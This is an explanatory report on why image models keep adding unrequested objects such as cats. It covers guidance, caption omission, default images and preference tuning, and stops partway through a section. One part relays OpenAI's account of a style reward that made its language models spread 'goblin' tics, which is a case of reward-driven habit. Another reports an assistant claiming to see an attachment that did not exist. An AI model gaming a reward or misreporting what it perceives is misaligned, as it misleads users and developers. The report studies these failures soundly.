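# Why image models keep adding the same objects, such as cats, and why telling them not to often fails

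## What does it mean for an image model to keep adding the same object?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most people use these models through a chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which passes the request to an image generator and shows the result. The pictures usually contain what the user asked for, but no prompt describes a whole scene, so the model fills in the rest with many things the user never mentioned. Sometimes the same unmentioned object keeps appearing.

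Suppose a user asks an image model for a kitchen, then a street, then a library. Every image includes a cat, though no prompt mentioned one. The user then asks for a railway station, adds "no cats", and gets a station with a cat on the platform. This example raises two questions, why the model adds cats unprompted and why the instruction fails to keep them out.

### What counts as a motif

In this report, a motif is an object or stylistic feature that recurs across a model's images though the prompts did not ask for it. The closest idea in the research literature is "object hallucination", which *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) defines as one or more objects that appear in an image but were not named in the prompt. Its examples are a bowl of apples that also contains oranges and a horse that comes with a rider. The paper treats unrequested attributes in the same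 way, such as a wedding cake that is always white and tiered, so the definition of a motif covers style as well as objects.

Taken literally, though, their definition also covers the plate under a burger, because the prompt "a burger" doesn't mention one. Few people would object to the plate. The prompt implies it, meaning that a person drawing the scene from the same words would probably include one. Similarly, a kitchen implies a worktop and a library implies shelves, but neither implies a cat. Other cases are less clear, such as whether a street implies pedestrians.

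Implied objects can be as hard to remove as motifs. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, from November 2024, a tester asked ChatGPT for a violin with strings but no bridge, the small piece of wood that holds the strings up. Three requests produced three almost identical violins, all with bridges. ChatGPT failed to follow the instruction, although this is an old result for the field. Unlike the cat in railway stations, however, the bridge is a normal part of what the tester requested.

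When an image model adds an unrequested cat to a kitchen, the rest of the picture still matches the prompt. In other errors, the whole picture is unrelated to the prompt. For example, a developer complained in the OpenAI forum post *Gpt-image-1-mini images are completely wrong* that the model had returned a sandwich, cookies or a pizza for prompts with no food in them, after more than 100 good images from similar prompts.

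A closer comparison is the default image, a picture that a model falls back on for many unrelated prompts that it cannot interpret. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) first wrote prompts by hand that triggered default images in the image generator Midjourney. They then analysed more than 750,000 images and found consistent defaults across unrelated prompts. Unlike a default image, which replaces the requested scene, a motif is added to a scene that the model could interpret.

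A single unrequested object is not a motif either. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life* describes a reviewer who asked ChatGPT for an animation of his own cat on the moon. The result showed the cat as an astronaut chasing a butterfly, which he had not asked for and which the moon does not imply. The butterfly would be a motif only if butterflies also appeared in his next several pictures.

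### How the picture gets made

Before an image model draws anything, a part called the text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which then guide the drawing. Most published designs use one of two methods to draw the image.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the developers take a captioned picture, mix in a known amount of random noise, and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict which part of it is noise, removes some of that, and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. The early steps tend to settle the layout, and later steps the detail. While the picture is still mostly noise, a dark smudge on the kitchen counter could become a kettle or a cat, and the network's predictions push it towards one or the other.

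An autoregressive model works more like the language model behind a chatbot. It represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a learned list that each stand for a small piece of an image. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, picks one, and repeats this until the sequence is complete. A decoder then turns the codes into pixels. Once a few tokens depict a pointed ear, the tokens for the rest of a cat become very likely.

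Companies often keep secret which method a product uses. The developers of Stable Diffusion published its code and weights (the learned numbers inside the network), so anybody can confirm that it is a diffusion model and experiment on it. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive in 2025. But it declined to say whether Images 2.0, released in April 2026, is diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). It called the model only a "generalist model" and "GPT for images". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* don't give an architecture either. So a mechanism that researchers find in Stable Diffusion may not apply to ChatGPT, and someone would have to test it there.

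The two methods have the same abstract description. Each draws a picture at random from a probability distribution, written p(image | prompt): the probability of each possible picture, given the prompt. For an autoregressive model one can write it out as a product over the tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

p(image | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | t₁, prompt) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂, prompt) × …

In a diffusion model the randomness comes mostly from the starting noise, which is why the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

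The prompt "a kitchen" doesn't specify the time of day, the colour of the tiles or whether an animal is in the room. The model cannot leave those parts of the picture blank, so it fills them in using probabilities that it initially learned from its training pictures. The probability of a cat is the sum of the probabilities of all the kitchen pictures that contain one, so a cat can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention cats.

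Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes an extreme version of this filling-in. Users asked the two assistants to "restore" a photograph without attaching one, and the assistants returned unsettling invented scenes instead of asking for the missing file.

Many image models do not sample from p(image | prompt) as it stands. They use guidance, a sampling method that pushes the picture further towards the prompt than the model's plain prediction would. At each step a diffusion model with guidance makes two predictions and combines them:

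e = e_u + w(e_c − e_u)

Here e_c is the noise the network predicts with the prompt (c for conditional), e_u is the noise it predicts with an empty prompt (u for unconditional), and w is the guidance weight. The sampler uses the result, e, to clean up the picture. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the formula gives e_c. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. People commonly ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, with w at about 7.5.

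Guidance can therefore magnify a mild association. If a prompt multiplies the odds of a cat by some factor, guidance approximately raises that factor to the power w. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of all the pictures a model would draw contain a cat, and 10% of its pictures of kitchens do. The prompt "a kitchen" then multiplies the odds by about 2.1. At w = 3, guidance raises that to about 9.4, and a third of the kitchens have cats. But if cats are rarer in libraries than in pictures generally, guidance makes them rarer still. So guidance could explain an excess of cats in kitchens and living rooms, but it is a poor explanation for cats everywhere.

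### Four places the cat can come from

In a chat assistant, the prompt that reaches the image model may differ from the one the user typed, so a repeated object could have several possible causes besides the image model itself.

The most obvious source is the model's weights. If p(image | "a kitchen") favours cats, then cats will appear for every user, in fresh chats as well as old ones. Users have tried to isolate this source by comparing ChatGPT with the API, which lets developers call the image model from their own programs. In a forum thread, *May 2026 — ChatGPT / API Image Gallery, Prompt Tips, and Help* (2026), one user sent the one-word prompts "woman" and "flower" by both routes. Both produced a young, attractive face in soft light for "woman" and a centred pink bloom for "flower". The user concluded that the model falls back on a narrow set of prototypes when the prompt contains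 little detail, which is a reasonable guess from a very small test.

Using an API does not fully rule out prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or rewords the request before it reaches the image model, because this can happen behind an API too. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* reported that researchers who used DALL-E 3, a now-retired OpenAI model, through developer access found that a rewriting step was placing dairy cows in pastures. A rewriter could similarly add "a cat dozing by the window" to a prompt, and the image model would then be following the prompt it received.

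The third possibility is session context, meaning the earlier messages and images in a conversation that the system can use for the next picture. OpenAI advertised this as a strength of GPT-4o, which could use details from a user's uploaded pictures in new ones. The same ability could carry a cat from the kitchen picture into the street picture. Soon after the release of Images 2.0, contributors to the forum thread *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips* complained that they kept getting the same picture within a session. They inferred that the generator was reusing data from earlier images, and later listed the fault as fixed.

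Finally, an assistant's memory carries facts about a user from one conversation to another. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory in May 2026, a contributor to *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)* (2026), another thread on OpenAI's forum, asked for an image that was "beautiful, magical and unique" and got something surprisingly close to their own usual style. Somebody who talks to ChatGPT about their cat every day might see that cat in the kitchens they ask it to draw. Images 2.6 can also store a pet's photograph for use in later chats, although the TechRadar reviewer asked for his saved cat by name.

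One line of probability puts the four together. Write r for the final prompt that the image model receives:

P(cat | request) = Σ P(r | request, session, memory) × P(cat | r, session)

The sum runs over every final prompt that the assistant might write. The first factor is the probability that the assistant turns this request into that prompt, given the conversation and what it remembers. The second is the probability that the image model makes a cat, given that prompt and any earlier pictures it can see. You can't tell from a cat in the finished picture which factor was large, and both may have been a little too high.

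A user can test where a repeated cat comes from by starting a new chat and then switching memory off. If the cat comes only from the session, it should disappear in the new chat. If it comes from memory, it should still appear in the new chat but disappear when memory is off. If it comes from the model's weights, it should keep appearing even in a new chat with memory off.

### Chance or habit?

Before looking for a cause, it is worth asking whether there is anything to explain. People are bad at judging this by eye.

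Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of open-ended scenes contain a cat. A user who makes eight independent images will see at least one cat with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so one unrequested cat doesn't suggest a problem. Three or more cats in the eight would happen about 4% of the time, which is mildly suspicious. A cat in each of five images has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A model that draws a cat 80% of the time would produce five in a row about one time in three, which makes the run about 33,000 times more probable than it is at the 10% rate.

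That result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it assumes a 10% rate. If the true rate for cosy interiors were 30%, five in a row would come up about once in 400 tries. The user also did not pick cats in advance, and would have been just as struck by five bicycles or five red umbrellas. If there are a hundred such objects, each with a 10% rate, the chance that at least one of them appears in all five pictures rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. Forum posts also tend to come from the users who got unusual results. If a million people each make five images, about ten of them will get five cats by luck alone.

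The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but pictures from one conversation may not be. If the first cat was an accident and the system then used that picture as context for the next four, the later cats are copies of the first. The cats would still be a motif, and still annoy the user, but they would be little evidence of how much the model's weights favour cats. The fourth picture in the opening example also needs separate treatment, because "no cats" changed the prompt.

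### How well documented is the cat?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled count of how often any image model adds cats that users didn't request, and no laboratory seems to have acknowledged or explained such a tendency.

The closest thing to a report of unrequested cats is a post in *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)*. Its writer tried the same prompt on several systems and recorded a cat from Microsoft's model, a cat from Gemini and, from xAI's Grok, "finally no cat lady". The writer doesn't give the prompt, but calls the exercise "Catography" and a mapping of semantic associations. The prompt may well have asked for a cat or hinted at one, which makes the post nearly worthless as evidence that models add cats unrequested.

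There are better reports of other motifs, and the one that best matches the opening example is about a style. In *Codex Image Generation Becomes “Infographic Locked” After a Render Error*, the forum user theriver described an image generator that started producing infographics for all kinds of prompts. Adding "no text overlays, no labels, no infographic layout" did not stop it. Starting a new chat did, but the style almost always came back. This report has every feature of the cat story, including the failed prohibition, and several people in the same group had the same problem. However, the users gave no count of how often it happened and could not identify a trigger.

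The laboratories' own documents do not fill the gap. OpenAI reported results for Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts designed to provoke forbidden content, and its evaluation of Images 2.5 covered similar categories, including sexual images, hate, extremism and self-harm. Neither evaluation counted harmless additions. OpenAI also described the training data for Images 2.5 only by broad origin, such as the public internet, partners and users, so outsiders cannot check how often the kitchens in it had cats.

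Academic benchmarks mostly miss the problem for a different reason. Kasaei and Rohban point out that these benchmarks check whether the requested things appear in the picture. A picture of a kitchen with a cat in it therefore gets full marks for the prompt "a kitchen".

Properly measuring how often a model adds cats would be fairly easy. If the true rate were 10%, around 400 images of open-ended scenes, each from a fresh chat with memory off, would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. Object-detection software could identify the cats.

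## Why would training data make a cat a likely addition?

An image model learns its probabilities from captioned pictures, so it may add an unrequested cat because its training set contains many of them. Cats might be common across all the pictures, or mainly in pictures of the sort of room the user asked for. Captions also matter, because if every picture of a cat came with the word "cat", the model would be unlikely to draw one for a prompt without that word.

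### How common are cats in the data?

LAION (2022), a German non-profit that releases training data, keeps a public list of biases that people have found in LAION-5B, its collection of several billion captioned pictures from the web. The list's only entry is that cats are the most represented animal. According to Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, developers trained the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion partly on this collection. The entry includes no count or method, so we don't know what share of the pictures show cats or how far cats outnumber other animals.

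Searching the captions for "cat" would not show how many of the images contain cats, because it would pick up cat-eye sunglasses and miss every cat that the caption leaves out. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) gives word counts for many concepts in the captions of LAION-400M, a smaller collection, but warns that such counts measure how often a thing is mentioned, rather than how often people mention it when it is visible.

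In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often 4,029 concepts appeared in web image sets. They searched the captions for each concept, ran an image-tagging model over the pictures, and counted the pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept. Then they compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of which generate images. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 1,000 pictures of something to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

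For the image generators, "performance" meant how attractive the pictures were and how well they matched the prompt. A model trained on many pictures of cats should therefore draw good cats on request, but this doesn't show that it will add them unasked. The matched count also leaves out pictures with a cat that the caption doesn't mention, which are the ones that matter most for this question.

The frequency of cats in the training data is also too low, on its own, to explain how often models add them. Training pushes a model towards the rates in its data, so if 1% of training pictures contain a cat, and users' prompts resemble the training captions, about 1% of the model's pictures should contain one. Being the most common animal could make a cat the most likely response to "an animal", or the most likely outcome for a vague furry shape halfway through denoising, but it would not put a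 cat in five pictures in a row.

Udandarao and colleagues also compared how often concepts appear in four of the sets. They found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although the sets differ greatly in size and in how their makers filtered them. OpenAI doesn't publish such counts for its training data, but to the extent that its pictures come from the web, the same things are probably common in them.

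### Which scenes do cats appear in?

An overall rate of 1% would be an average over very different scenes. Cats appear far more often in photographs of sofas than in photographs of motorways, so a model that has learned these associations will add cats far more readily when the prompt describes a sofa.

The best measurements of this kind concern people rather than cats. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took captions containing "person" or "people" and made two more versions of each, replacing that word with "woman" or "women" in one and "man" or "men" in the other. They generated a picture from each version with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, using the same starting noise within each group of three. Their largest set had 51,219 groups. They then used object-detection software to list the objects in the pictures. Because only the gender word changed in the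 prompt, any consistent difference in the objects had to come from that word.

The objects differed between feminine and masculine prompts, mostly the ones that nobody had requested. The researchers scored each object from 0, if it appeared only with feminine prompts, to 1, if it appeared only with masculine ones. In pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made from one set of captions, salad scored 0.22, meals 0.25 and children 0.31, while skateboarders scored 0.89. Clothing had the most extreme scores. Objects that the prompt named showed no significant difference in most of the caption sets.

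These scores are relative. A score of 0.22 for salad means that most of the salads appeared with women, but it doesn't show how common salads were in the pictures. The detection software also made mistakes. In a check of 100 pictures, people and software agreed on the presence of only 227 of the 346 nouns in the prompts. The software reported just 8 nouns that people could not see, so it probably missed objects much more often than it falsely detected them.

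Wu and colleagues also distinguished two ways an unnamed object can get into a picture. Stable Diffusion has a mechanism called cross-attention, which links each region of the picture to the prompt words that influence it most. A basket may appear in a region that the word "picnic" controls, although the prompt doesn't contain "basket". Other objects, such as grass, can appear in regions that no word controls strongly, because they fit the rest of the scene. The gender word affected both kinds of object. A cat could similarly come from the word "cosy", or from a sofa and a blanket that the model has already started to draw. Deleting "cosy" from the prompt would help more if the cat came from that word.

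None of this examines the training data, so it doesn't show where the model learned its associations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap. It labelled the people throughout LAION-400M, with over 276 million bounding boxes, and counted what appeared alongside whom. A straight-line fit on those co-occurrences predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if models mostly copy such associations from their training data.

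Work on unrequested objects is still a small part of the research on bias. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and listed three under stereotypical objects, one of which looked for ties in pictures of men and handbags in pictures of women. Researchers could easily adapt the method to cats by generating a few hundred pairs of images from the prompts "a kitchen" and "a cosy kitchen", using the same starting noise within each pair, and counting the cats for each prompt.

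### What happens when the caption leaves the cat out?

Co-occurrence still doesn't explain why a model would add a cat when the prompt doesn't mention one. For that to happen, the training set must include pictures of cats whose captions don't mention them.

In an invented set of 1,000 pictures of cosy rooms, 120 include a cat, and 70 of those have a caption that mentions the cat.

| | Caption mentions a cat | Caption does not | Total |
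|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in the picture | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| No cat in the picture | 0 | 880 | 880 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A prompt such as "a cosy room" resembles the 930 captions that don't mention a cat. Of the pictures with those captions, 50 (5.4%) contain a cat anyway. Captions seldom state what is absent, so the captions of these 50 pictures are like those of the other 880, and the model cannot tell from the prompt whether to draw a cat. If it has learned correctly from the data, it will draw one 5.4% of the time.

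In general, if a is the share of these pictures that contain a cat and m is the share of those cats that the captions mention, then

P(cat | no mention) = a(1 − m) / (1 − am)

With a = 0.12 and m = 70/120, this gives 5.4% again. If the captions mentioned every cat, the rate would fall to zero, and if they mentioned none, it would be the full 12%. Replacing web captions with longer and more accurate ones raises m. A developer who does this should therefore get fewer unrequested cats from prompts that resemble the new captions, though a prompt as short as "a cosy room" may not resemble them.

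Real captions leave out much of what is in the picture. In *Visual Genome* (2016), a collection of pictures whose objects crowd workers labelled by hand, the average picture contains around 21 different objects, far more than a normal caption could name. Udandarao and colleagues found that the caption and the picture had no concepts in common in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, 14% in LAION-Aesthetics (a subset of more attractive pictures) and 36% in a set from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

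But an object that captions often omit won't become a motif unless it is also common in scenes like the one in the prompt. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), a study of how many pictures of a person a model needs before it can imitate them, checked 100,000 random LAION pictures for ten celebrities. Abraham Lincoln was the extreme case. Face-matching software found him in 52 pictures, and only one of the captions mentioned him. Captions therefore omitted him 98% of the time, but he appeared in only about 0.05% of the pictures that didn't name him, and people don't complain that models add him unprompted.

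In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) measured a similar caption effect in Stable Diffusion. They compared the share of women in its pictures of 62 occupations with the share in the training pictures. Many training captions stated the person's gender, but the prompts did not. For "engineer", 10% of the generated pictures showed women, the same share as in the training pictures whose captions did not state gender. Across all the training pictures for "engineer", the share was about 25%, so the model seemed to exaggerate its data when compared with the full set.

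Across all the occupations, the apparent exaggeration averaged 12.57 percentage points. It fell to 8.66 when the researchers compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions had no gender words, and to 4.35 when they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts. So most of what looked like the model's own bias came from comparing its output with the wrong part of the data. The same mistake is possible with cats. In the invented example, the right comparison for "a cosy room" is the 5.4%, not the overall 12%.

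Seshadri and colleagues also found that people's captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones, presumably because people mention what they find surprising. If people caption animals in the same way, they will nearly always mention a cat in a railway station and often leave out one on a sofa. Models trained on those captions would then add cats to living rooms but very few to stations, so caption omission is a good explanation for the kitchen in the opening example but a bad one for the station.

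### How could 5% become a habit?

At 5.4%, a user would see a cat in about one cosy room out of nineteen and would probably think nothing of it. Guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, could raise the rate. In idealised form, it makes the probability of a picture x, given the prompt c, proportional to

p(x)^(1−w) × p(x | c)^w

where w is the guidance weight.

Suppose that cats appear in 1% of all pictures and 5.38% of pictures of cosy rooms, and treat "cat" and "no cat" as the only two possible pictures. With w = 3, "cat" gets a weight of 0.0538³ / 0.01², or about 1.56, and "no cat" gets 0.946³ / 0.99², or about 0.86. Dividing 1.56 by the total shows that about 64% of generated cosy rooms would have a cat, compared with 5.38% in the data.

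The result depends heavily on both the guidance weight and how common cats are elsewhere:

| Guidance weight w | Rooms with a cat, if 1% of all pictures have one | Rooms with a cat, if 3% of all pictures have one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 98% | 39% |

If LAION is right that its collection has more cats than any other animal, a model trained on it will draw cats better and may add them more often at w = 1, where guidance amplifies nothing. At higher settings, guidance amplifies the differences between cosy rooms and other pictures. If cats are common in both, there is less of a difference to amplify.

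Real guided sampling does not follow this density exactly, because the sampler combines its two predictions at every noise level instead of forming the idealised density first and then adding noise to it. The pictures of engineers give a rough idea of how much this can matter. Suppose that half the faces in the training data are women's, and that the model without guidance would draw women as 10% of engineers, as the comparable captions suggest. Under the idealised formula, that share would fall to about 0.1% at w = 3, and to practically nothing at the usual 7.5. The generated pictures still showed 10%. The real effect was therefore much weaker than the formula predicts, unless the unguided model would have drawn far more women than its captions imply or the researchers used little guidance. The 64% is best read as an illustration of how guidance could amplify a small preference.

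DeepDream, which Google released in 2015, is an older and more extreme example of amplification. It altered a photograph to strengthen whatever patterns an object-recognition network had faintly detected, then repeated the process on the altered version. Dogs' eyes and snouts spread across clouds, trees and buildings. The network had been trained on images in 1,000 categories, over a hundred of which were dog breeds, so many of the patterns it could detect were parts of dogs.

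DeepDream is weak evidence about modern products because it had no prompt and its network was not an image generator. It also had no baseline like guidance's prompt-free prediction, so a pattern could take over merely because the network detected it easily. DeepDream therefore fits the idea of one animal appearing everywhere better than guidance does.

### What does a model draw when it has almost nothing to go on?

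If a cat were a model's favourite subject regardless of the scene, it ought to show up most clearly when the prompt gives the model nothing to work with. Researchers have tried this on Midjourney. Simonen and colleagues, in their study of default images, wrote 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to recognise. The prompts fell into six groups:

- rare or invented names, such as "Kirk Kirkson"
- misspelt words
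- web addresses
- words in Finnish and Tagalog
- glitch tokens, which are strings known to cause odd behaviour in language models
- syllables and abbreviations, such as "BCD"

The researchers searched an index of 5.8 billion captioned pictures for the prompts, so that they could favour prompts that were absent or rare. Ten pictures recurred among the 520 resulting images, including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat, which they named "Lady-Birdhead". Women's portraits, birds, clouds, trees and flowers came up repeatedly. Older versions of Midjourney often produced butterflies, fish or floating islands. These results don't support the idea that Midjourney falls back on cats.

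They then varied one thing at a time. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, gave different default images with some of the same motifs. Asking for a cubist or oil-painting style changed the look but kept the motif. Midjourney versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced very similar pictures from the same prompt, while older versions produced more surreal ones. Joining two unrecognised prompts still gave a default image, but joining twenty rarely did. When they put an unrecognised word into a longer prompt with ordinary words, Midjourney drew the things it recognised, and the default image disappeared. Image models recognise kitchens, streets and libraries, so this fallback is unlikely to explain the cats that appear in them.

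The wider search of Midjourney users' images found 4,715 clusters of possible default images, just under 5% of the pictures examined. All the prompts in that search were very short, so little can be inferred from this figure about ordinary use. None of the ten pictures from the manual study appeared again. The researchers think this is because they used the same seed throughout that study, whereas most users get a random one.

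Simonen and colleagues think gaps in the training data probably cause default images in general, but they explain Lady-Birdhead differently. Portraits of women in feathered hats are common in the history of art, so Midjourney's developers probably trained it on many of them. The researchers think the model mistook the feathers for a whole bird, which they call a perceptual bias rather than a bias in the dataset. This is an interpretation of the pictures, since they had no access to the model or its data. The two explanations also overlap more than the wording suggests, because a training set presumably has far more feathers on birds than on hats, and the model could have learned from this that feathers usually come with a bird.

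People created a messier version of the same test in 2026 when they asked chat assistants to redraw or restore a picture without attaching one. In Android Authority's own trial, Gemini invented pictures when there was no attachment, but returned a blank white image unchanged. ChatGPT asked for the missing attachment, but invented a scene when the reporter uploaded a blank white image.

In a widely shared example from *Gemini’s Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, the blogger Ludditus asked Gemini to redraw an attached picture that did not exist. His prompt described "the fat cat" as afraid of the mouse, and Gemini drew a frightened calico cat with a small mouse. Because the prompt mentioned the cat, the picture is not evidence that Gemini adds cats by default.

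A ChatGPT conversation that Ludditus also collected is a little more suggestive. ChatGPT wrote that it could clearly see an attached picture, and described a grey tabby in a fraying harness on a purple blanket with stars. The post doesn't include the user's messages, which may have mentioned a cat. The tabby appeared only in ChatGPT's text because the image request had failed. If the user hadn't mentioned a cat, the language model might have supplied one before any image model was involved.

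Several people in the same collection asked the model to redraw an attached image as clumsily as possible in the style of MS Paint, a basic drawing program. They all used the same wording, which specifies a style but no subject, so it is a good way to look for a default. But most of the pictures were posted without their exact prompts, and people shared the strangest ones, so counting the cats in them would not show whether cats are a default.

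## Can training on human approval turn a small preference into a habit?

After an image model has learned from captioned pictures, developers often train it further on people's judgements of its output. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most of the openly released image models on LMArena, a site where users vote between pictures from competing models, have had some of this training. If people like a kitchen slightly better with a cat in it, this second stage could make cats much more common in the model's output than they were in the original data.

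### How votes change a model

People compare pictures made from the same prompt and choose the one they like better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a picture and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the picture. The developers then adjust the generator's weights so that its pictures get higher scores.

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn scores into predicted choices. If pictures A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

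P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and an advantage of 0.2 gives 55%. So if raters choose the kitchen with the cat 55 times in 100, the reward model should learn to score it about 0.2 higher.

A generator trained only to raise its score could end up making the same few high-scoring pictures over and over. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, the training then tries to maximise

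average of r(x) − b × KL(p′, p)

Here p is the original model's distribution over pictures, p′ is the tuned model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p′(x)/p(x)) over pictures x from the tuned model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number b sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. The best solution is

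p′(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call the right-hand side p*. The quantity to maximise then equals b log Z − b × KL(p′, p*), which is largest when p′ and p* are the same.

Suppose that 5% of the original model's kitchens contain a cat, that a cat adds 0.2 to the score, and that b = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a cat by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The new probability is 0.05 × 7.4 / (0.05 × 7.4 + 0.95), or about 28%. Cats have become more than five times as common because of a 55 to 45 preference that a rater might not notice having.

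The raters also have no way to object to the repetition, because each of them sees only a few pictures at a time. A rater may like the kitchen with the cat, but nobody looks at a hundred kitchens together and sees that 28 of them have cats.

Unlike guidance, a reward can also add cats to scenes where they are rarer than usual. If people like the cat equally in a railway station, training multiplies the odds there by the same factor, although it needs a much smaller b to make much difference:

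| b | Odds of a cat multiplied by | Kitchens with a cat (5% before) | Stations with a cat (0.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 2,981 | 99% | 75% |

Actual training only approximates the formula, partly because developers stop before the model has settled. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a small penalty of this kind on two image models. They also tested versions from five points in training and kept the best, so no single value of b would describe how far their models had moved.

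### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's language models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. It is the best-documented case of a developer tracing a habit back to a reward, though it concerns text rather than images.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

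The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The hidden prompt behind the personality called for playful language, which partly explained the mentions. But they also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. It took outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets scores, and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words. OpenAI did not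 publish how much higher the scores were, so the formula above can't predict how much the reward should have increased the use of those words.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in the Nerdy samples during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The formula would not predict this, because it treats every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt can change its behaviour on others. If image models behave the same way, rewarding cats in cosy rooms might be enough to put some in railway stations, even if raters do not like them there.

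The habit could also grow stronger when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for the next round of training, as they often do. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. A model trained on those examples would use those words more often even before any new reward applied. In the kitchen example, the tuned model put cats in 28% of its kitchens. A second round starting from that model, with the same reward and the same b, would raise the figure to 74%.

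A wider search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the personality was retired. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having a Nerdy setting.

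As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt of its coding tool, Codex, which is text the model receives before the user's message. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, five other named creatures and all other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI gave no figures for how well this worked.

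OpenAI's account is persuasive because the reward, the concentration in one personality and the spread during training all fit together. But OpenAI was describing its own models without sharing the underlying data, and it did not report training the same model with and without the reward. It also didn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human votes or some other way of scoring the style.

The closest example to an image in this case is an anecdote in The Decoder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

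### Do image models lose variety in the same way?

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model with public weights, in several ways to score well on HPS-v2.1, a public reward model trained on human preferences. They then generated pictures from 3,200 prompts, divided equally between tests of variety in faces, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting and colour. The prompts named the desired features, so a model could do well just by following the prompts.

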